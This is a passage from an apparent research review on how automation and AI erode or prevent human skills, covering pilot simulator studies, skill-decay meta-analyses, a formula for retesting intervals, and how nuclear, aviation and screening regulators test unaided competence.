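Airline pilots have worked with advanced automation for decades, so any loss of skill has had time to develop. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. They flew with the autopilot on, then by hand while following a display that told them how to steer, and then by hand from the basic instruments alone, which only two said they ever practised.

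The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. As they approached the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying from basic instruments and in 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble at the busy moment when they had to break off a landing and climb away. According to the paper's table, they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases from basic instruments but only 2 of 32 with the steering display, though the accompanying text reverses these figures.

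The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. They had to use older radio beacons, which they had all learned to use in training but no longer practised with. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But they had trouble keeping track of their position and remembering what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

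The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of failures. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many did not deal with it well. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed from their altitude, and five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised handling odd instrument readings at their airlines did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

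This pattern matters for human oversight because supervising a system depends mainly on knowing what is happening and recognising faults. These pilots would have looked well prepared in a short test of hand-flying.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep these mental skills if they actively follow what the automation does and lose them if they don't. This fits the results, but with 16 pilots it remains a guess. A less conscientious pilot might both daydream more and navigate worse, regardless of how automation had affected his skills.

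Nobody had tested these pilots in the same way before they spent years with automation. They had probably lost some skill at navigating, since all of them had trained with radio beacons. The case for skill loss is weaker for instrument failures, because three of the 16 recalled little training in them and some may never have been good at handling them.

### Recent practice and total experience

If pilots lose skill without practice, those who have recently flown by hand should do better than those who haven't. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested this in *Flying the Needles* (2016) with 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Random selection is important because pilots who volunteer may be more confident of passing. The pilots flew a landing approach by hand using basic instruments, in four groups: short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers.

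Long-haul pilots followed the ideal path less accurately. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy significantly better than total flying experience or years since flight school. A pilot with thousands of hours of experience may therefore be worse at this task than a much younger colleague who has practiced it recently.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. Seven captains and two first officers strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet in a licence test. All the pilots had four simulator sessions a year, so regular training had not been enough to keep everyone within the limits.

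The captains were also about 20 years older than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice was not the only difference between them. The four-group design partly addresses this problem by including young pilots on long-haul routes and captains on short-haul ones. The type of aircraft could still have affected the results.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that hand-flying skills survive well. Part of the explanation is that Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely pilots held a path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still land safely. But seven of 27 captains fell outside the licence limits, which is more than a slight decline, and it would be unwise to assume that physical skills last without practice.

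The studies show that people lose skill when they don't practice, and automation is one common reason they don't. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too, but they land far more often than long-haul pilots, so they get more chances to fly by hand. Similarly, a radiologist whose software reads most scans could stay in practice if she still read enough of them herself.

### Accountants after their software was gone

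Office workers face the same risk, but researchers have studied them less. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services company whose managers decided to stop using a program that handled the accounting for its fixed assets, the equipment and other property a company keeps for years. The program had seemed to work well. Once it was gone, the accountants turned out to have lost skills, and they and the company had to find ways to recover.

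The researchers conclude that automation played a key part in this loss, and that such a loss may not be obvious while the system is running. This is a real example of what Gan and Gan's model predicts. A later case study by the same group, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), again links the automation of office work to a loss of skill.

A case study like this cannot show how much skill people have lost, because nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some employees may also have joined after that and never done the work by hand. Losing a program also causes difficulties unrelated to skill, since people have to rebuild records and procedures even if they understand the accounting.

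### Beginners who never learn

Clean experiments are easier to run on people who are learning something new, because they have no existing skill to lose and researchers can decide at random who gets the AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers tasks that required a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, all of them took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and those who had not averaged 67%. The assistant did not make the engineers significantly faster on average.

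Engineers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the researchers did not assign people to these ways of working, and the more curious engineers may have asked more questions and learned more in any case.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. The chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. The students then took an exam without help. Those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as students without AI, so their gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

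Both experiments give stronger evidence that people fail to learn than the colonoscopy studies give that people lose skills, because the experiments' groups differed only by chance and in the help they received. But both experiments were short. An engineer who scores 50% on a quiz right after first using a new library might still master it over the following months, if her job gives her a reason to. Testing for the never-skilling that Bainbridge foresaw would take a study lasting years.

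AI can also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally, and reported that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. Still, a trainee could plausibly learn from a green box that shows her at once what she has overlooked, because she still has to handle the camera and decide what the growth is, whereas a chatbot that writes out the whole solution leaves a student much less to do.

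### How to tell lost skill from lost effort

The mammogram experiment can isolate a loss of effort, because it compared conditions with and without the help, with no time for skill to fade in between. The experiments on engineers and students can isolate a failure to learn. None of the studies of experienced people can isolate a loss of skill. The pilots and accountants had no earlier scores to compare with. The Polish and Norwegian doctors did, but their studies had no similar group of doctors who went without AI over the same months.

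Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works under both conditions in a random order. To test whether doctors lose skill, researchers would need to randomise the doctors as well as the patients. Some doctors would work with AI for several months while others worked without it, and then the two groups would swap. A change in season, workload or waiting list would affect both groups alike. The researchers should also record withdrawal times and eye movements, which would show whether doctors were hurrying or searching less thoroughly.

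The speed of recovery would be another clue. If doctors returned to their old detection rate within a day or two of learning that the AI had been permanently removed, their attention had probably slipped. If they needed weeks of practice, they had more likely lost some skill. Pedersen and colleagues may already have the data for a rough version of this test, which would compare each doctor's first and last unaided examinations after the AI was removed.

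An employer can do something similar without a trial. If a radiologist's unaided score drops, the hospital can tell her that the software will be off for the whole next session and test her again on new scans of similar difficulty. If her score recovers at once, that suggests a lapse in attention, and she may not need retraining. But the hospital should still worry about the first score, because software usually fails without warning.

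## How fast do unused skills fade, and how often should people be tested?

People usually lose a noticeable part of a newly learned skill within months of their last practice, but the rate varies so much that no single test interval suits every job. An employer can work out an interval if it knows how good its staff are now, how good they need to be and how fast they forget. The last of these is the hardest to find, because most research covers people who stopped doing a task altogether, whereas a radiologist who uses AI software still reads scans every day.

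### What happens when people stop practising

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising it and took another test later. It measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of scores. Someone who was average at the end of training and then lost one standard deviation would score below about 84% of the original group.

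| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

For the loss after more than a year, Arthur and colleagues report 1.4 in their abstract but 1.27 in their table. Both figures come from only three results.

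The table combines studies that used different tasks, so it does not show how one person forgets over time. The different tasks must partly explain the uneven figures, since people do not forget more in a week than in two months. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, and some tasks were as artificial as memorising nonsense syllables.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis with studies from the same years but included only skills that involve movement, such as resuscitation or steering. In studies that measured accuracy, the average loss was only 0.13 after a week or less, but 2.51 after more than a year. The early loss in the older analysis therefore seems to come largely from the kinds of tasks it included.

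Tatel then added newer studies, for a total of 457 reports. According to the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost about 0.08 standard deviations a month in accuracy and 0.06 in speed. They lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for scores that combined the two, as many medical tests do.

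These averages may be too optimistic. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, people did better on the later test than at the end of training. Most of those results came from tests given within a week of training, when people may still have been learning, but some people probably relearned the skill during the test. A score averaged over ten attempts can hide a poor first attempt, and Tatel points out that the first chest compressions may decide whether a patient survives. For the same reason, a hospital preparing for a software failure should look at how its radiologists do on the first few unmarked scans.

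Skills learned in workplace training fade in a less regular pattern. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between how long people went without using their training and how much they forgot.

### Why judgement fades faster than hand skills

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. But they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Mengelkoch and colleagues advised pilots to practise well-learned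 hand skills occasionally and mental skills more often, however well they had learned them.

Arthur and colleagues found a similar difference across many tasks, with an average loss of 1.15 for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. Some researchers had expected mental skills to fade less, because people can rehearse them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people did so, and their result suggests that mental skills are vulnerable to fading without rehearsal.

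Feedback is probably part of the explanation. A pilot who drifts off course sees a needle move and corrects the error, so he can regain some of his handling skill within minutes. But if he forgets a step in a procedure, there may be no immediate sign of the mistake. Similarly, a radiologist who no longer thinks to look for a rare kind of bleed gets no signal from the image that she has missed it.

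Hand skills also get more repetition. A pilot makes small corrections throughout a flight but seldom has to diagnose a faulty instrument. According to earlier reviews cited by Arthur and colleagues, the most important protection against forgetting is to keep practicing a skill after first getting it right. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect in their own analysis, but few of the studies they included reported how much extra practice people had.

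Not every procedure fades quickly, however. Arthur and colleagues found a smaller loss for fixed sequences, such as preflight checks (0.71), than for continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target or solving problems (1.04). They had expected the opposite. They suggest that this was because mainly mental work produced 85 of the 120 results for continuous tasks, compared with 24 of the 58 for fixed sequences. How much a task depends on memory and judgement may therefore matter more than whether its steps come in a fixed order.

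Hand skills also need some practice, as the long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* showed. But an employer that tests a whole job at one interval should set that interval by the essential skill that fades fastest. For a radiologist, this is more likely to be recognising an unusual bleed than operating the viewing software.

### How working beside a machine differs

The pilots in the 1971 study did no flying for four months, but Casner and colleagues point out that pilots of automated aircraft still have two ways to keep their skills. They can sometimes switch the automation off, and they are supposed to check its work as they go. For instance, when the flight computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should make a rough calculation of their own.

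If pilots do this, they may forget more slowly than people who have stopped flying. But they can also rely on the computer and stop thinking about the flight. In Casner and colleagues' simulator sessions, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand using the basic instruments.

A radiologist who works with image-marking software still interprets images and writes reports, but she may seldom search an image before the software has marked it. Her work records will show a full year of practice even if she has done almost no unaided searching. An employer therefore has to count the time since she last searched images unaided, which few employers record.

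Someone who returns after six months away also expects to be rusty, but the radiologist may not, because she gets good results with the software every day. She may also have got into the habit of waiting for its marks, which someone who had simply stopped reading scans would not have done. The forgetting rates from studies of disuse could therefore be too high or too low for her.

### From a rate of loss to a test interval

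Gan and Gan use a simple rule for how skill changes. Next month's skill is the share of today's skill that survives, plus whatever new practice adds:

*S*(next month) = *q* × *S*(today) + *u*.

Here *q* is the share that survives each month and *u* is the gain from practice. If someone loses 3% a month, *q* is 0.97. With no practice, *u* is zero, and after *n* months a starting skill *S* has shrunk to *S* × *q*ⁿ. The longest safe interval is the time it takes to fall to the required skill *R*. Setting *S* × *q*ⁿ equal to *R* and taking natural logarithms gives

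*n* = ln(*S* / *R*) ÷ (−ln *q*).

Suppose a radiologist's unaided skill is 40% above the requirement and she loses 3% of what remains each month. Then *n*, the number of months until she falls to the requirement, is ln(1.4) / −ln(0.97), or about 11. If her hospital tests her once every two years, she could spend about 13 months below the requirement before the next test.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of loss, as these intervals in months show.

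| Starting skill | 1% lost a month | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% above the requirement | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 40% above | 33 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Twice the requirement | 69 | 23 | 14 | 7 |

Regular practice can greatly lengthen the interval. If the same radiologist loses 3% a month but her unaided reading adds back 2% of the required level, she stays above the requirement for about 26 months instead of 11. If the reading adds 3% of the required level each month, she never falls below it. This is one reason to record unaided practice as well as test scores.

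The formula's result also depends on which score counts as zero skill. Gan and Gan set zero at the level of people without the specific training, because that level does not fade. Suppose guessing scores 50% on a test, the pass mark is 70% and the radiologist scores 80%. Measured from 0%, her score is only a seventh above the pass mark, and the formula gives an interval of about four months. Measured from the guessing level, she has 30 points and needs 20, so the interval is about 13 months. An employer that uses raw percentages can therefore get a very misleading interval.

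A loss of 3% a month is only an example, and it is slower than the published averages. If people lose a constant share of their training gains each month, they lose about 10% a month if half is gone in 6.5 months, and about 5% if half is gone in 13 months. At those rates, a margin of 40% would last only about three to six months.

Experienced staff may do better than this. Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues (2020), in *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, reviewed studies of jobs where mistakes can be dangerous. Novices who did not practise after their initial training lost skill faster than novices who could practise, and faster than groups with little or mixed experience. It is reasonable to expect a radiologist with 20 years of unaided reading to forget more slowly than a new trainee, but her employer should check this.

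The longest interval Interface proposes for its competence reviews is one year. By the same formula, someone who did no practice and lost 3% of her unaided skill a month would have to start 44% above the requirement to still meet it after a year. At 5% a month she would have to start 85% above it, and at 10% she would need about three and a half times the required skill. A yearly test of unaided skill is therefore reasonable for people who keep practising or forget slowly, but risky for people who do almost no unaided work.

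### Allowing time for help to arrive

If retraining takes months to work, testing people on the last day their skill is still sufficient is too late. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their remaining skill each period and new training starts to help only four periods after the automated checker fails. The organisation needs a skill of 1 throughout. If it starts with 1, it has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it meets the requirement only at the start.

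To still have 1 after three periods of loss, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. The calculation uses three periods rather than four because the new training begins to count in the fourth. In general, if help takes *L* periods, the organisation needs *R* ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1) at the start. At the same rate of loss, it would need about 2.1 times the requirement if help took eight periods and about 3.2 times if it took twelve.

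For the same reason, tests should be closer together. If the radiologist loses 3% of her skill a month and help takes four months, her hospital should test her after about eight months instead of 11. If she loses 10% a month, even a 40% margin is hardly enough, because her skill falls below 1.372 times the required level within a week.

The hospital may need a smaller reserve. Trainees may already be close to qualifying, outside experts may come sooner, or the software may be working again before the new training takes effect. Radiologists who read scans by hand during the failure may also regain some skill as they work, though too late to help the first patients. If one radiologist fails a routine test, the hospital can take her off unaided work while she retrains, as long as enough of her colleagues still meet the requirement, but it cannot do this when the software fails for everyone at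 once.

### How far to trust the calculation

The formula assumes, on weak evidence, that people lose the same share of their skill every month. Tatel found that a straight line described the loss of speed about as well as a curve did. Some curves fitted the accuracy data better, but they implied that people would eventually improve with longer disuse, so Tatel used a straight line for accuracy too. The accuracy line begins with a small drop soon after training. If this line is right, a 40% margin in accuracy lasts only a little over two months, compared with three months under the formula.

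Time away also explains only a small part of how much people forget. In Tatel's analysis, it accounted for about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy and 5% for speed. The rest came from other differences between the studies, such as the task, the people and the training. Real-world tasks faded more slowly than laboratory ones, at least for accuracy, so an average across tasks is a poor guide to any one job.

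People also lose skills at different rates. If an employer sets the testing interval by the average rate, roughly half of its staff may already be below the requirement by the time they are tested, assuming they all started with the same margin. Someone who loses 5% a month instead of 3% uses up a 40% margin in less than seven months. The interval should therefore suit the people who forget fastest, unless the employer can identify them and test them more often. Vlasblom and colleagues call for more research on individual differences and on the best interval for refresher training, especially for complex skills outside medicine.

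The starting margin is also uncertain. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test of 100 cases with an error and 100 without measures a skill of 2.46, on their scale, with a standard error of about 0.8. If that skill is 40% above the requirement, the margin is only 0.7, so the test cannot reliably distinguish someone with a comfortable margin from someone who barely meets the requirement. It also cannot detect the loss of 0.37 that the model predicts for a single period.

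An employer can still estimate how fast its own staff lose skills by testing many people, waiting longer between tests and recording how much unaided work each person does. The estimate has to allow for regression to the mean, which can make forgetting look faster than it is. Gan and Gan's solution is to score two halves of the test separately and use one to correct for chance in the other, since good luck on one half does not carry over to the other.

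Hardly any rates of skill fade exist for people who work with AI. The fall in adenoma detection among the Polish doctors can't be used as one, because nobody knows how much of it was due to lost skill. Gan and Gan's 10% figure is hypothetical.

An employer without its own data would be safer starting with short intervals and lengthening them if scores do not fall. For a critical skill that people rarely practise unaided, a first retest after about three months seems sensible, since a 40% margin could be gone by then at the average rate for accuracy. Frequent tests take time, but they may slow the loss. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task, including earlier tests, although speed did not clearly benefit.

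## How do regulated professions already test their people?

Reactor operators, airline pilots and the people who read cervical smears and mammograms must regularly show that they can still do their jobs. Their tests often include some unaided work, but no regulator designed them to measure how well people do the whole job without automation. Researchers have little direct evidence that the tests prevent harm, because nearly everyone in each profession takes them, leaving no untested group for comparison.

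Regulators mainly use recency rules and proficiency tests. A recency rule requires a set amount of recent practice before a person can do a job. A proficiency test is one that qualified people must pass repeatedly to keep doing the job. Britain's breast screening scheme is less strict because it has no fixed pass mark.

| | Recent practice | Test | Pass mark | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
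| Reactor operators (US) | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | Set in the plant's programme | Retraining and a retest, usually off shift |
| Airline pilots (US) | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | For captains, a check every year, with another check or simulator training in between | An examiner judges each manoeuvre | No airline flying until the pilot passes |
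| Cervical smear readers (US) | None in the testing rule | 10 slides every year | 90% | Retest, then rechecking of all work, then a stop |
| Breast screening readers (UK) | About 5,000 cases a year | 60 cases twice a year | None; comparison with colleagues | Advice and further training |

### Reactor operators

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each person who operates a reactor's controls. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the government's online copy of the rules (eCFR), requires power plant operators to actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator before returning, including a complete tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures.

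This recency rule keeps operators familiar with the plant, but it does little for their emergency skills, because most shifts are uneventful. The NRC covers those skills through continuous retraining. Its rules list 27 exercises, 12 to be done every year and the rest every two years. Operators can do them on a simulator if the plant offers no opportunity. The exercises include responding to a loss of electrical power, changing the reactor's power with the control rods in manual, and dealing with a fault in an automatic control system. Bainbridge recommended this kind of hands-on practice in 1983.

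With the NRC's approval, a plant may replace the list with its own programme, based on an analysis of what the job requires. Senior operators get credit for an exercise even if they only direct it while somebody else works the controls.

Every operator must pass a written examination in each two-year training programme and an annual operating test, in which she carries out a broad sample of tasks. The rule contains no pass mark, though 80% is the usual standard for the written examination. The NRC interprets "annual" as once in each calendar year in its procedure for inspectors, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). A plant could therefore test someone in January of one year and December of the next, almost two years apart. Plants typically test near the middle and end of each programme, though, so the usual gap is about a year.

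The plant writes, gives and marks these tests, which creates a conflict of interest because every operator who fails leaves it with a shift to fill. The NRC used to concentrate on examining individual operators when they renewed their licences, but *Information Notice No. 95-24* records that it shifted its attention to how well plants run their own programmes. Inspectors therefore watch operators at work and in training, usually every quarter, and collect the test results every year. Every two years a team of at least two inspectors spends about a week at the plant, partly to see whether the plant's examiners notice operators' mistakes. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's tests, it can give its own.

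A failure rate of 50% or more can also prompt a wider inspection of the plant's training. A plant with 40 operators could have 19 fail without reaching that threshold. A plant where nobody ever fails may need just as much attention, because its tests may be too easy.

If an operator fails, the NRC may require evidence that she has completed more training before she returns to her duties. Inspectors also check how the plant responded to the failure, for example whether it took her off shift, retrained her and tested her again.

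These tests only partly measure unaided skill. Operators practise manual control and equipment failures, but the rules don't require a session in which they run the plant with its automatic controls off. That would make little sense for some functions, such as shutting down a reactor, which automatic systems do faster than a person could and operators aren't expected to take over. The useful test covers the work an operator would have to do if a particular system failed.

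### A more flexible route for new reactors

The NRC published new reactor rules, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the older licensing routes, so existing plants can keep operating under the rules above.

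Part 53 sets no fixed number of shifts. Under eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant proposes how it will keep operators in practice and bring back those who have fallen out of it, and the NRC must approve the plan. Operators take a complete examination at least every 24 months, with no separate annual operating test. If an operator lost 3% a month of a skill she did not practise between tests, she would keep about 69% of it after one year and 48% after two.

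Under the new rules, an operator who fails or misses the examination must stop work until she has completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The older rules leave this partly to the NRC's discretion.

Part 53 gives even more freedom to "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designs do not depend on operators to deal with an accident. eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* lets these plants set the interval between examinations in their own programmes, again with the NRC's approval.

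Regulators can reasonably ask less of operators if the plant needs less from them. But these operators will also get less practice in ordinary work, so they will need more deliberate training in anything the plant still relies on them to do. The NRC can insist on that when it approves a programme. A fixed minimum would protect the skill even if the reviewer were lenient, though it might also make operators practise things the new design has made irrelevant.

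### Airline pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bars pilots from serving on an airliner unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft, or in a suitable simulator, in the previous 90 days. Pilots who haven't must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

Captains also take a proficiency check at least once a year, and about halfway between checks they need either another check or a simulator training course. First officers can replace more of their checks with training. Many large airlines instead follow programmes that the FAA approves individually.

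During a check, an examiner judges each manoeuvre and may coach a pilot who gets one wrong, then let him repeat it. A pilot who still does not perform satisfactorily cannot fly for the airline until he passes. Coaching on the spot is an efficient way to retrain pilots, but a pilot's first attempt is the best evidence of how he would cope with a sudden failure, and the airline loses that evidence if it records only the final result.

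Section 121.423 of the FAA's rules requires pilots to do some of this work by hand: slow flight, flying with unreliable airspeed readings, recovery from a bounced landing and from dangerous pitch or bank angles, and a complete instrument departure and arrival. The departure and arrival matter most here because they resemble ordinary flying, and airlines must both train and test pilots on them.

However, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance circular for airlines, includes flying with some automated systems on in its definition of manual flight. A pilot may move the controls himself while the automatic throttle manages his speed and a display shows him where to steer. He could pass such a test without doing the mental work of navigation, the skill Casner and colleagues found most degraded.

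Pilots also have good reason to use as much automation as the examiner allows. One pilot who conducts checks on the FAA's behalf told government auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during an evaluation, to reduce the risk of a mistake. Using the autopilot is sensible in a test and often in flight too, but a pass may then be weak evidence of the pilot's own skill. An examiner who wants to measure unaided performance has to specify which systems stay off.

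### The FAA's attempts to encourage manual flying

In January 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Gan and Gan note that the agency cited an increase in manual handling errors. That July, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the aircraft get too slow and failed to abandon the landing properly.

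Members of Congress then asked the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General to examine how the FAA oversaw pilots' use of automation. For the office's report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. They concluded that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had analysed industry-wide data to check this. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

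Despite the alert, two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, though its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the nine airlines specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual skills in initial simulator training.

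The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to keep their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to the new manual exercises in its 2013 training rule, which airlines did not have to follow until 2019. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA did not explain how it knew that those exercises would be enough.

In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-9* (2016), an advisory committee of airline training specialists advised against setting a minimum amount of manual flying, such as ten hours a month, because its working group knew of no evidence for any particular target. The committee wanted airlines to encourage manual flying and leave the timing to the captain, who would consider the weather, traffic and the crew's fatigue.

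The FAA adopted this approach in its circular of November 2022, almost ten years after the alert. The agency advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and possibly whole flights. It also advises airlines to avoid quotas unless they have validated scientific evidence for them. The circular is not binding, but the FAA lists it as active. In *Hands on*, King recommends similar habits to people who fly their own jets and turboprops. Most of them fly far less than the 700 to 900 hours a year that an airline pilot may log.

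The FAA already enforces a quota of three takeoffs and landings, and the NRC enforces a quota of shifts. A good argument against quotas is that a pilot who is two hours short at the end of the month might fly by hand in bad weather to make up the time. But a rough minimum can be better than none, especially if people can meet it on a simulator.

Evidence is also lacking partly because manual flying is not measured. Many airlines already collect detailed flight data, which could show how long each pilot flies with the autopilot off. They could compare those hours with the pilots' results on unaided checks to see whether a minimum number of manual hours would help. This would raise privacy concerns, and pilots might reasonably fear that the airline would use the data to punish them, so the two would need to agree on how the airline could use the results.

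### Testing whether pilots notice errors

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation, but the auditors found that the FAA's tests covered this job poorly. Pilots have to monitor the aircraft's path, the state of the automation and what the other pilot is doing. In a 1994 study of 37 accidents involving U.S. airlines, the National Transportation Safety Board found monitoring errors in 31.

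Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The FAA's testing standards covered a few monitoring items, such as engine settings during takeoff. Its inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring except by listening for the remarks pilots are supposed to make aloud. A pilot can make those remarks on cue without thinking about what the instruments show, much as the operators Bainbridge described could fill in a log without taking in the numbers.

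Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings or departures from the planned route. An examiner could introduce such changes without warning, as planted errors. The auditors wanted the FAA to develop such measures, but the agency would not accept metrics as the basis for training and instead offered guidance on pilots' monitoring duties.

The auditors wanted more because members of an industry working group believed that pilots concentrate on the skills that examiners test. If that is right, a test that covers only hand-flying may lead pilots to neglect monitoring.

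### Cervical smear readers

American rules for people who read cervical smears specify unusually precisely what happens when someone fails the test. Newspaper reports in 1987 exposed laboratories that rushed through smears and missed cancers. Congress passed a law requiring individual testing the following year, but the national programme did not begin until 2005.

Both the technologists who screen slides and the pathologists who make the final diagnosis take the test. Each person has two hours to examine ten slides and sort them into four categories: unsatisfactory, normal or benign, mildly abnormal, and severely abnormal or cancerous. A correct answer earns ten points and the pass mark is 90. Calling a severe abnormality or a cancer normal loses five points because the error can lead to a patient's death, so anyone who makes it can score at most 85 and fails.

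Under section 493.855 of the federal health rules, someone who fails the ten-slide test must take another within 45 days of learning the result. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain her and have every cervical slide she reads re-examined until she passes a 20-slide test. If she fails that too, she must stop reading cervical slides until she has completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed another 20-slide test.

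These steps keep one bad day from ending someone's career. They also protect patients after the second failure without immediately depriving the laboratory of a reader. Their weakness is that she can keep working as before for several weeks after the first failure. Requiring a colleague to recheck her slides from that point would add little work if the retest took place quickly.

Many laboratories now use imaging systems that scan each slide and direct the reader to the areas most likely to be abnormal. The federal testing rules do not require people to work without such a system, but they do address help from another person. A pathologist who normally sees slides only after a technologist has screened them may take the test on slides already screened by a technologist in the same laboratory. A pathologist who works alone must take it on unscreened slides.

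This choice matters because a pathologist who passes with a technologist's help has not shown that she can screen slides alone. In government figures for 2005, about 7% of technologists failed the first test, as did about 10% of pathologists who worked with a technologist and about a third of those who screened slides alone. The two groups of pathologists probably differed in other ways, including how many smears they read, so the gap does not measure the value of the technologist's help.

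### Breast screening readers

In Britain's breast screening programme, two people normally read each woman's mammograms. Under long-standing guidance, each reader should read at least 5,000 cases a year. Readers also take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which gives them sets of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes twice a year. They mark anything suspicious and decide whether they would recall the woman for more tests.

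Readers get feedback soon after finishing a set, so they can look again at a cancer they missed while they still remember their reasoning. They can also compare their results with those of other readers across the country. The organisers look for readers who do much worse than their colleagues. These readers usually get advice and further training rather than automatic suspension.

Comparing readers with their colleagues adjusts for a hard set of cases, but it can't detect a decline that affects everyone. If all readers lost skill at the same rate after the programme introduced AI, each would keep the same rank. To detect such a decline, the organisers would have to include some old cases, or new ones of known difficulty, and compare the scores with earlier years.

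Researchers have also used PERFORMS to test AI. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham compared 552 readers with a commercial AI system on the same two sets of cases. When adjusted to match the average reader, the AI detected 91% of cancers and the readers detected 90%. The AI correctly cleared 77% of normal cases and the readers 76%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

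This provides two of the three scores that Gan and Gan recommend, for the person alone and for the AI alone. A session in which readers use the AI would provide the third.

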